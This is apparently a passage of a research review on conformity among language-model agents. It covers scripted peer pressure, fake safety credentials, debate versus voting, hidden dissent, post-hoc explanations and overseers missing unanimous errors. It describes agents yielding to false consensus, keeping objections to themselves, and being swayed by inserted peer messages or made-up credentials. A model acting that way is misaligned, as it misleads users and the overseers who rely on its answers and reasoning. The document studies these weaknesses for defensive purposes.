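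The twelve models conformed 13.3% of the time on average across nine tasks. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions unaided conformed 10.4% of the time, about a third of the rate for Asch's volunteers. A given model tended to conform more on tasks that the other eleven did worse on, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the overall rate to 6.7%.

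The comparison with people is loose because Asch's volunteers could see the right answer at a glance, while most of the models' tasks were science questions and logic puzzles. On the one task copied from Asch, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs, five of the twelve models conformed more often than his volunteers did. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

When one of the seven peers gave the right answer, the average conformity rate stayed about the same (14.1%), and five models conformed more. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer mostly kept the wrong answer until the correct peers were near or in the majority, roughly as an agent that counts answers would. The four largest models conformed a little less with each additional correct peer.

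Conformity also depended on how the peers were described. Soffer and colleagues told the models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers Blue or Green, without explaining what the groups were. Conformity was 16.4% with Blue peers and 4.2% with Green ones. Labelling wrong peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity to 19.6%, and labelling them as lacking that credential lowered it to 6.2%. Conformity reached 35.8% when six wrong peers held the credential and the only correct peer did not. These labels carry no information about the question, and the model cannot verify them. Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of the group labels.

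### How much of the effect needs a peer

A model in this kind of experiment reads both a wrong answer and a statement that somebody holds it. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six small open-weight models answered a question, read six inserted lines, and answered again. In the main control, the lines just repeated "The answer is B" and named no speaker. This overturned 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked the model to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered persons lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

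So most of what looks like peer pressure here is a response to an asserted answer, whether right or wrong. When the unattributed lines gave the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their mistakes.

Conformity rates depend heavily on the prompt, so a rate means little without the prompt that produced it. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each conformed on at most 16.9% of trials on average. In one of Hu and Qu's tests, six lines attributed to "a person" overturned 91.5% of the same two models' correct answers, on questions from two of the same test sets. Little of this gap arises because Hu and Qu usually pushed the wrong option that the model found most likely, since a randomly chosen wrong option still overturned 60.7% of answers in their main experiment. The rest presumably comes from wording and layout.

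All these models are well behind the current best. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times, for example one that called the soup at a plain-looking café "surprisingly ____". It then chose among four words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten scripted participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

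With ten participants, that word's share rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had written it in at least 5% of its free answers. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far from it in meaning. These shifts are not errors, since several words fit each blank. But they suggest that newer models still follow a claimed consensus when the claimed answer is plausible, as the mistakes that most need catching usually are.

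### Keeping the good changes and blocking the bad ones

Peers can improve a model's answer or spoil it, so an obvious safeguard is a filter that accepts only the improvements. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested whether a model has the information it would need to filter this way. In the main tests, the model answered a multiple-choice question, read a scripted summary of its peers' answers, such as "3 chose (B)", and answered again. Hu wrote the summaries to disagree with the model's first answer and included no reasons.

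The argument rests on a simple identity. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that picks out harmful changes has to detect whether the first answer was right. (Hu counts every other change as beneficial, even if it replaces one wrong answer with another. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a third of the switches to a peer's answer were of that kind.)

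Hu then measured how well a model's own signals predict whether its answer was right. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. They included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its answers, and readings of its internal activity. A filter strict enough to catch about 95% of harmful answer changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier given the model's written justification for its change scored 0.46, no better than chance. Editing the model's internal activity along the direction associated with being right changed how often it revised its answer, but did not separate good revisions from bad ones.

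This is a real obstacle for a model that knows only how many peers disagree with it. But the ceiling depends on the model's information, and in these tests the peers added only a count. If the message also contained the incorrect step 3 × 27 = 71, the model could check it and learn something about whose answer is right. The identity would still hold, but the filter could use this extra information.

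Hu goes further and argues that debate cannot produce correct answers that the participants do not already have. Tests in which a model is told only how many peers agree cannot establish this for peers who show their reasoning, and Du and colleagues reported debates in which every agent's first answer was wrong but the group's final answer was right. This is consistent with Hu's own advice to add information before the revision, for instance by solving the problem again from scratch or calling a tool.

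### What a yielding model still computes

A model that adopts the majority's answer may still be internally working towards its own. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, one to five scripted peers all asserted a wrong answer, such as Rome, and nobody mentioned Spain.

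With three peers, the share of questions on which the model gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. (The Madrid example is easier than most. Only 14 of the cases of giving in, all from one model, involved capital cities.)

Ni and Zou then examined the moment when a model that gave in began its new answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a network's internal state tends to produce. The intermediate fact behind the model's original answer ranked among the top 100 candidates more often than an unrelated fact did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 in Llama. When Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer, Llama's figure rose to 25, so these models can derive the fact again from the question while stating the majority's answer.

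A model that switches to its peers' answer does not necessarily still believe its old one. In the two Qwen models, pushing the internal state towards the original intermediate fact brought back the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated fact. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma and Llama. For oversight, the finding is a reason not to treat unanimous statements as proof that every agent reached the same conclusion, but it does not yet provide a better way to count votes. Ni and Zou also ran a small free debate among three copies of each model. After the first exchange, votes read from internal activity were no more accurate than the stated ones.

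Hiding a model's earlier answer also changed how often it gave in, raising the rate from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B and lowering it from 90% to 71% for Llama. Peer-review systems differ in how much of its own history each agent sees, and this difference alone could make the same model seem likely or unlikely to give in.

### Peers that run but have no problem to solve

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) ran actual models as the peers. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 copies of a model discussed a policy, such as a full return to the office. The prompts gave 16 copies a private objection and told the other four to support the policy. Over two rounds, randomly drawn speakers took turns, each reading everything said so far. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the objectors did not voice opposition.

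YS also varied the support behind the policy, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from a chief executive or a government. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88%, and it was highest for the weakest cue. The rates may have been similar because the weak cues were not very weak. The instructions for writing the scenarios required dissent to carry a social penalty at every level of support.

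Other design choices also raise the rates. Objectors were prompted to share their thoughts "while fitting in", and neutral statements counted as conformity. Rates were still 52% to 92% when the prompts omitted both the instruction to fit in and a sentence implying that others were in favour.

These results suggest that an agent with an objection may keep it to itself, and peer review depends on reviewers stating their objections. The results don't show error in the usual sense, because the policies have no right answer. Adding one dissenter did not help much. YS inserted a scripted message from someone with "serious concerns" who asked whether anyone else felt the same. For seven of the eight models, open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26 of the 100 scenarios. The message named no specific problem with the policy for the other agents to evaluate.

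### What a real peer adds to the same words

With the same settings, a model's next answer has the same probabilities whether the peer message in its prompt came from a real peer or was typed in by an experimenter, as long as the wording is identical. Soffer and colleagues defend scripted peers on the grounds that every multi-agent system puts the other agents' output into a prompt as text. They are right about the first response, so comparing first responses to identical prompts cannot show whether a model treats real peers differently from invented ones.

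One difference is that a real peer's answer depends on the problem. If the sum in the earlier example had contained 3 × 28 instead of 3 × 27, a peer that worked on it would probably have given a different number, whereas a typed claim changes only when the experimenter changes it. Agreeing with a real peer can therefore be a sensible policy, but an Asch-style test scores that policy as a failure.

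A small calculation shows how far the two can come apart. Take three agents that each get a two-option question right two times in three, independently of one another. Agent A learns that both of the others disagree with it. The probabilities are

$$P(\text{A right, both peers wrong}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{2}{27}, \qquad P(\text{A wrong, both peers right}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{4}{27}.$$

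When A is outnumbered in this way, its peers are right two times in three. If A always gives in to them, its accuracy rises from 67% to 74%, the same as a majority vote. But the Asch-style test counts only the cases in which A was right at first, so an agent that always gives in has a conformity rate of 100%. An agent that never gives in has the best possible rate, 0%, although its accuracy stays at 67%.

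The gain depends on the peers' independence. If one had copied the other, they would be right only half the time when they disagreed with A, and A would gain nothing by giving in. An experimenter can reproduce the relation between a peer's answers and the correct ones, for instance by scripting peers to be right at a known rate or by replaying recorded messages, but none of the scripted tests above did so.

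Another difference is that debaters give reasons, though scripted peers can give them too. Ni and Zou tested versions in which the peers stated an intermediate step. When the peers gave only a wrong answer, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma and Llama gave in on 8%, 39%, 25% and 90% of questions, respectively. The rates were 0%, 6%, 24% and 8% when the peers stated a correct intermediate fact but drew a wrong conclusion from it, and 8%, 49%, 52% and 97% when they stated a false intermediate fact and reasoned correctly from it. Showing a step seems to protect the reader when the error is easy to see, and to make the claim more persuasive when it is not. These comparisons were exploratory, and the messages also differed in length, but the results suggest that giving reasons does not always favor the truth.

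A scripted peer keeps its answer whatever agent A writes, so the only change the experiment can record is A moving towards its peers' answer. In a live exchange, the peers can reply to A and may change their own answers. A's objection may, for example, lead two peers to correct wrong answers while A's own answer stays the same.

Running peers do not guarantee these advantages, as the tests with running agents show.

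| | Peers | Answers come from work on the question | Reasons | A reply can reach the peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues | Scripted | No | None | No |
| Hu, main tests | Scripted | No | None | No |
| Hu, groups of agents | Running | Yes | None | Only as a changed answer |
| Ni and Zou, main tests | Scripted | No | An intermediate fact, in some conditions | No |
| YS | Running, apart from one inserted dissenter | No, the prompts assigned the opinions | Short statements of opinion | Yes |

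Each of Hu's groups had 6 to 24 live agents, which answered a question and then revised their answers over three rounds. The agents shared their answers, sometimes with a confidence score, but not their reasoning, so an agent with the right answer could not show the others why it was right. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time. Groups that started mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time, so a correct minority usually lost.

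### Susceptibility and correction

Scripted peers work well for measuring susceptibility, meaning how much a given text changes a given model's answers. The experimenter can vary one thing at a time, such as the number of peers or their labels, so any difference in the answers comes from that change. If the peers were models running live, their messages would also vary from trial to trial with their own accuracy.

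The scripted test closely resembles one practical risk, an attack in which someone inserts a false peer message or a false safety credential into a system. The attacker also uses a script and will not accept correction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, accordingly list fabricated peer responses among the ways to test a single agent. To study how errors spread through a group, they recommend simulations with running agents, because each agent's behaviour depends on the messages it has already received.

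The harm from susceptibility also depends on how often a right agent faces peers who are unanimously wrong, which may be rare among agents that know the subject. With three scripted peers, Llama gave in on 90% of questions. In Ni and Zou's free debate, on up to 200 facts that each model knew, only 29 Llama agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one in the first exchange, and the other three models had 6, 3 and 2 such cases. These results are compatible because the free debates seldom produced the pressure that the script applied every time.

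A low conformity rate does not show that a group will correct its errors. Suppose two models, tested separately, each keep the correct answer of 246 when seven peers answer 256. One writes only "246", while the other also explains that 3 × 27 is 81, not 71. An Asch-style test gives both the same score, and if the peers' answers are scripted, each model remains outvoted seven to one. If the peers are instead live models that read the explanation, they can check the multiplication.

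## Experiments that trace the effect of real peer messages

An agent that reads its peers' messages also gets a second attempt at the question, so researchers need the self-reflection control to measure what the messages add. Two studies from 2026 used this control with real peer messages, and both found that agents readily adopt their peers' answers, right or wrong. A third study used opinion questions and newer models, which argued at length but seldom changed their answers.

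### The same agents with and without peers

Hao and colleagues gave the five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Excluding eight that lacked second-round data left 5,200 pairs of agent and question. Each agent then answered again in three separate conversations. All three prompts included the question, the letter the agent had first chosen, and a request to reconsider. One prompt added nothing else, another added the other four agents' answers, and the third added their answers and their reasoning.

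Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of pairs in the self-reflection control, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The 46.9% can't all be credited to the peers, because 55% of the agents that changed after seeing their peers' answers also changed in the control, though not always to the same option.

The control's results depend on the wording of the prompt. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted to answer again and 16.7% when prompted to reconsider. A control therefore has to use the same instruction as the condition it is compared with, as this one did.

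Among the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer in the control, it adopted a peer's answer 29.3% of the time when it saw only the peers' answers. In another 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers but switched when it saw their reasoning.

| What the agent did | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
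| Changed in the self-reflection control | 727 | 452 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Adopted a peer's answer on seeing answers alone | 349 | 295 | 316 | 960 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 | 487 |

The last row gives no evidence that reasons help correct answers more than wrong ones. But it isn't a fair test of reasons in general, because the agents most likely to accept a correct answer had probably already switched.

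The counts also understate how well the agents chose, because an agent cannot adopt a right answer that none of its peers gave. Of the 1,811 agents that held a stable wrong answer, 891 had no correct peer. Of the other 920, 38% corrected themselves after seeing their peers' answers, while 20% of the 1,466 agents that started out right switched to a wrong answer. Part of this gap arises because agents that started out right tended to have more peers who agreed with them. After adjusting for that, Hao and colleagues estimated rates of 33% and 24%, so the agents preferred right answers, but only modestly.

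Agents often gave up a correct answer when none of their four peers shared it. They switched to a peer's answer in 68% of cases when they saw only the peers' answers, and in 96% when they also saw the reasoning, though there were only 98 such agents. Seeing the reasoning also helped agents whose answer was wrong and shared by no peer. When at least one peer was correct, it raised their correction rate from 60% to 76%. The prompts may partly explain why agents gave up correct answers, because they showed each agent its peers' full working but only the letter of its own answer.

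In a further test, Hao and colleagues made up the peers' answers to control how many were right. They chose 250 questions on which an agent gave a stable wrong answer, and showed the agent four peer answers without reasons.

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's second answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, three of the four peers gave the same wrong answer, and changing the fourth peer's answer from a different wrong one to the correct one gained only 8 points. Most of the improvement came once the shared wrong answer no longer had a majority. An agent that counts answers would behave roughly this way, although these agents could have reworked the question after seeing the correct option.

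Hao and colleagues found that three models adopted a peer's wrong answer most often when the peer gave a plausible argument about the question. They picked 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had looked susceptible, told the model that it had earlier chosen the right option (true about half the time), and showed it a single peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when the peer gave no reasons, 78% when the peer added generic text that would suit any question, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, adopted the wrong answer in 20% and 23% of cases when the peer gave no reasons, and in 37% and 54% when it gave the specific false argument. Generic text lowered DeepSeek's rate to 12%. The messages differed in length as well as content, so the exact size of these effects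 means little.

None of this improved the group's answers. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after reading its peers' reasoning. But a majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% both after self-reflection and after reading peers, compared with 76.22% for a vote on the first answers. Compared with self-reflection, reading peers corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Individual accuracy can easily rise without helping the vote. If three of five agents are right and the other two join them, average accuracy goes from 60% to 100%, but the majority vote was already correct.

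Hao and colleagues also tried to block the harmful changes. They trained a classifier to predict from the first answers which agents would follow their peers, and told the 20% most likely to do so to switch only if they could name a concrete fault in their own answer. Among those agents, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The instruction did help when the researchers used the answer key to apply it only to agents that were right, but an overseer without the key couldn't do this. Hu had the same problem with scripted summaries.

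Because each agent revised only once, the messages were real but the exchange was barely live.

### How a peer's message changes the reader

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) ran longer debates among three copies of one small open-weight model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, and 1,700 have a reference answer. The agents answered alone and then exchanged full responses for three rounds, which gave them time to reply to objections. The self-reflection control used the same prompts for each round but left out the other agents' responses.

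To find out when an agent changes its answer, Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had switched, cut its written reasoning short, appended the phrase that introduces a final answer, and recorded which option the model then gave the highest probability. In the most informative version, they removed all of the written reasoning, so the agent had read its peers' messages but had not yet written anything.

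| Changes already fixed before any writing | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| In debate | 65% | 52% | 49% |
| In the self-reflection control | 22% | 35% | 13% |

So in about half to two-thirds of the switches, the agent's explanation came after its choice. A transcript in which an agent carefully reasons its way to a peer's answer may therefore be a poor record of why it switched. The agent may still have considered the peer's argument, since a model can process an argument while reading it. The comparison with the control is also a little unequal, because peers give the agent a specific alternative, whereas an agent reconsidering alone could move to any option.

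In two checks on Qwen, Batra and colleagues replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. The gap between debate and control stayed at 47 points with repetitive filler but shrank to 5 with reasoning about a different question. They take this to show that arbitrary reasoning-like text does not preserve the effect, but most of the shrinkage came from the control, where the rate rose from 16% with filler to 48% with unrelated reasoning. It isn't clear why unrelated reasoning would make a solitary agent's next answer more predictable.

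The next experiment separated what a peer answered from why. The outcome was the agent's preference for the peer's answer $Y$ over its own previous answer $X$,

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each option. Compared with a prompt without peers, the peer's final answer alone raised $m$ by 0.59 in Qwen, the reasoning without its final line raised it by 1.31, and the full message raised it by 1.95. In terms of odds, the answer multiplied the peer's chances against the agent's own answer by 1.8, the reasoning by 3.7, and the full message by 7. Reasoning thus accounted for 69% of the two separate effects added together. The share was 60% in Gemma. In Llama, which Batra and colleagues report only for the moral questions, it was 66%.

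These shares probably overstate the influence of reasons, because a worked solution usually reveals its answer even without the last line. They also measure only how much a message sways its reader. The mathematical models left open whether agents give a sound argument more weight than a popular one. The finding that reasons have more influence than bare answers does not settle this question, because reasons can be false.

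Agents also gave more weight to text that the prompt attributed to them. In a debate, the prompt labels one earlier response as the agent's own and the rest as its peers'. Batra and colleagues swapped the agent's response with a disagreeing peer's, leaving the labels in place and the wording of both responses unchanged. Preference shifted towards the text under the agent's own label by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between 2 and 4. Moving the agent's own slot to another place in the prompt had almost no effect (at most 0.03). An agent therefore resists its peers partly because of a label, whether its own answer is right or wrong.

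Descriptions of the peer also affected how much weight the agent gave its answer. In this test, the agent read one peer response with a short note describing its author as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on such questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised the preference for the peer's answer by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing the status from ordinary to professor raised it by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79, respectively. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description.

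The experimenters made up the descriptions, and the models could not check them. Putting record above rank is sensible if the descriptions are true, but a false record would presumably influence the models just as much as a true one. The safety credentials that Soffer and colleagues put in their prompts had a similar effect.

Batra and colleagues also tested how a peer's message affects the model internally. They blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text, between the message and everything after it. This removed the message's whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, where most layers carry information forward in another way. A monitoring tool that tracks only attention would miss part of a peer's influence in models built like Qwen.

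### Agreement that carries less evidence

Debate made the groups slightly more accurate and much more uniform. Voting after three rounds instead of on the first answers raised accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2% in Qwen and by the same 1.2 points in Gemma, while the half-point gain in Llama could be chance. In Qwen, most of the gain came from academic reasoning problems, where accuracy rose by 15 points. On most other kinds of question, its accuracy stayed the same or fell.

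Wrong unanimity rose in all three models. In Qwen, all three agents gave the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions after self-reflection and 9.8% after debate. In Llama, the rate went from 11.8% to 19.2%, and in Gemma it rose by 3.6 points. (The full range of increases, before rounding, is 3.1 to 7.4 points.)

After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and on 9.8% all three agents were wrong together. An overseer who used disagreement as a warning sign and checked only the questions on which the agents still disagreed would miss about nine in ten of the group's errors. For Llama, the figure is 86%.

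When agents began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen, this share was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the lone dissenter won about as often when wrong as when right. When the initial majority was wrong, all agents ended up giving its wrong answer in 76% of Qwen and Llama debates, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, in the self-reflection control.

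Batra and colleagues extended the debates to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Among groups that initially disagreed, between 94% and 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% in the control. By the formula for effective independent voters, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while three agents reflecting alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Between 70% and 90% of all debating groups did not change their answers after the first round.

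When the number of effective voters is close to one, the agents' final agreement counts as one piece of evidence, however many agents take part. This doesn't prove that the debate lost information. If three independent agents that are each right two times in three take a vote and all adopt the winner, each agent's accuracy rises to 74%, yet the number of effective voters is exactly one because they always agree. An overseer who wants to know how much independent support an answer had should look at the answers the agents gave before they talked.

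This experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of a reply. The control removes the peers altogether, so the difference between debate and control combines the effect of reading messages with the effect of being able to answer them.

### Arguments that leave positions in place

Qian studied debates on 50 questions that have no correct answer, taken from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each group consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixture of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. Each member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph defending it. Members then replied to one another for four turns in pairs or five turns in groups of three. At every turn, a member also recorded its current option, its position, and how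 far it agreed with the message it was answering, but the others saw only its reply.

As described earlier, friendly or hostile instructions changed how much agreement members expressed but had little effect on their choices. Members of pairs switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and 92.2% to 96.6% of final options matched the initial ones. Mixing models from different developers changed how often members disagreed but not how often they switched. These choices had no self-reflection control, so some of the switches might have happened without a peer.

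Members switched options mostly when they strongly agreed with a peer's objection. They switched in all 35 such cases among the GPT-5.6 pairs and in 55% of 20 cases among the mixed pairs. When they kept disagreeing, they switched at most 3.1% of the time. In Qian's example of a concession, GPT-5.6 Terra had answered a question about homosexuality with "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that people ordinarily understand the question as asking whether gay people and their relationships deserve condemnation, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra's view of homosexuality had hardly changed, but it now read the question differently.

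Qian also measured how strongly Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling favoured their options by reading the probabilities the models gave to each letter. When Qwen had seen only the question, it gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 46%. At its next turn, with its stated answer in the conversation, this rose to 93%. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Later arguments hardly changed these probabilities. Qian attributes the rise to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate.

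The arguments had some effect on how the models rated their own earlier reasoning. Qian had each model rate its previous paragraph after reading either the peer's actual reply or neutral filler of about the same length. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, while Inkling's rarely changed. The drop in Qwen's ratings was not enough to change its conclusion.

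Finally, Qian tried to provoke changes by privately instructing one member of a mixed pair, in 300 cases, to argue against the message it was answering. The share of instructed members whose replies leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but they switched options in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

### Why agents yield in one study and hold firm in another

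The headline rates differ more than the underlying behaviour because they cover different cases. Hao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the agents disagreed, about a fifth of the total, while Qian counted every turn, including the many in which a peer had just agreed. Qian's breakdown implies that, after a peer disagreed, members switched options a little over a fifth of the time in the GPT-5.6 pairs and about 12% in the mixed pairs. Both rates are still below the 29.3% for GPT-4o, but much closer to it than the headline 4% or 5%.

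When copies of a model disagree on a question, the model is also unsure of the answer, and unsure models yield more. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how consistent the answers were, and then had a user suggest a different, wrong option. Depending on the subject, the models switched on average 10% to 29% of the time on questions they had answered identically every time, and 30% to 40% of the time on the others. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, the gap was large on economics questions (5.5% against 21.9%) but small on medical diagnosis (16.6% against 18.1%). Models may treat peers differently from users, but Soffer and colleagues found a similar pattern with scripted peers, where models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest.

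Agents may also have differed because some could see more of their own earlier argument than others, which may explain part of the remaining difference. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, an agent saw only the letter of its earlier answer. Qian's members saw their own paragraph and replies, and swapping the labels showed that models give extra weight to text marked as their own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that Batra and colleagues tested also saw their own previous responses and still converged.

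The subject matter does not explain it either. In the Qwen3.5-9B debates, unanimity rose most on moral trade-offs (by 37 points over the control) and public policy (by 34), the questions most like Qian's, so even a small model can evidently change its answers substantially on matters of opinion. Differences between models are the more likely cause, especially since the models that Ni and Zou tested gave in to the same scripted pressure at very different rates.

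Qian's explanation is that the members had the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so a peer's message seldom contained a consideration the reader had missed. In the Terra example, the switch came when a message did contain one. Qian proposes giving agents different information or tools instead of different instructions about tone, but the study did not test this.

The evidence suggests that a model changes its answer when it is unsure or when a message gives it something new. The change may not improve the answer, because an unsure model can adopt a common error and the new material can be a false argument. Sticking to an answer is no more reliable as a sign of quality, since a model may do so only because it has just stated that answer.

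### Newer models, different information and open-ended work

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models that Batra and colleagues tested are small enough for researchers to examine their internal activity. All of these models are far behind the best current systems. When Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with newer models, the rates were very different. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and in the control they changed 12% of their answers. Seeing its peers' answers made Qwen3-Plus less likely to change its own, with the rate falling from 74% in the control to 48%.

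The near balance between corrections and new errors was more consistent than the rates were. Among agents that had kept their answer in the control, peers' answers led to 40 corrections and 39 new errors in DeepSeek, and 39 corrections and 37 new errors in Qwen3-Plus. These numbers are small, but they give little reason to expect newer models to be much better at telling which peers to follow.

Better reasoning may even make a group less able to recover from a shared mistake. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a task close to Qian's proposal, in which agents hold different clues and must combine them to find the right answer. In each round, the researchers recorded each agent's answer to the group and asked it, in a separate query, what it would answer if nobody could see.

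Their mathematical model starts from a group that is almost entirely wrong. Let $c$ be the share of occasions on which an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. Let $a$ be the share of those agents that also adopt the answer privately, and let $\gamma$ be the rate at which agents who see dissent correct themselves, minus the rate at which it misleads them. The correct minority grows if corrections outpace conversions to the majority:

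$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the group can recover if agents hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

Models that reason before answering hid their dissent less often than other models, but they were also more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private. This lowered the threshold enough to put them on the wrong side of it. Switching reasoning off in the same models raised the gain from discussion, as did an instruction to answer honestly. An instruction to value cohesion reduced the gain. When Mansuri and colleagues made every dissenting agent state the majority's answer, the gain almost disappeared. However, agents could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per message, so a reasoning model could not argue for its answer.

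Using identical copies of a model limits what peers can offer. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, half of the agents with a stable wrong answer had no peer with the right one, so they could not have corrected themselves by adopting a peer's answer. Models from different developers might make different mistakes, but Qian's experiments with mixed groups could not test this because their questions had no right answers.

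Fixed options also make conformity unusually easy. When a question has a short list of answers, several agents can choose the same wrong one, and an agent that disagrees can see immediately that it is outnumbered. Reviewers of a long proof or a computer program may each find a different fault, and a fault that only one reviewer reports need not contradict what the others wrote. The author can then check each reported fault on its merits without first deciding which reviewer to believe.

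## Comparisons of live exchange with voting and self-correction

Whether live exchange is worthwhile depends on what else the same computation could do. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solve word problems with awkwardly large numbers, exchange answers and reasoning twice, and then vote. The groups got 58.8% of the problems right, more than double the 25.6% for a single copy answering once. Ten copies that revised their answers just as often without seeing each other's got 61.0% and used less than a third as many tokens.

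The result therefore depends on the baseline. A single answer is the weakest baseline, because almost any method that uses more computation beats it. A vote over independent answers uses as many agents as a debate but gives each only one attempt. Repeated self-correction applies the self-reflection control to a whole group of agents, who each revise alone and then vote.

Debate uses so many tokens because the agents read far more than they write. In the example, the ten agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem with or without peers, but the text they had to read grew from about 3,100 tokens to 15,800. (Reading usually costs less per token than writing, so token totals overstate the difference in price.)

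### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared a vote among five agents with three forms of five-agent debate. In the first, every agent read all the others' responses. In the second, each agent read only some of them. In the third, a central agent read the others' responses and wrote the updated response. The seven tests covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two chatbot replies is better.

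| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Choi and colleagues ran each form of debate for two, three and five rounds, and the vote had a higher average than all nine versions with both models. The vote also needed only a third as many responses as a two-round debate in which every agent revises.

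The results behind the averages varied by test. With Qwen, the vote's lead over the two-round debate in which every agent read all the others came entirely from arithmetic (99% against 76%) and word problems (94% against 89%). On the other five tests, debate tied once and led by 1 to 3 points four times. With Llama, the vote led on five of the seven tests. Agents rarely make the same arithmetic mistake, so arithmetic is close to the ideal case for a vote. It is also the task on which Du and colleagues reported debate's clearest lead over voting in 2023, so their result evidently does not carry over to every model.

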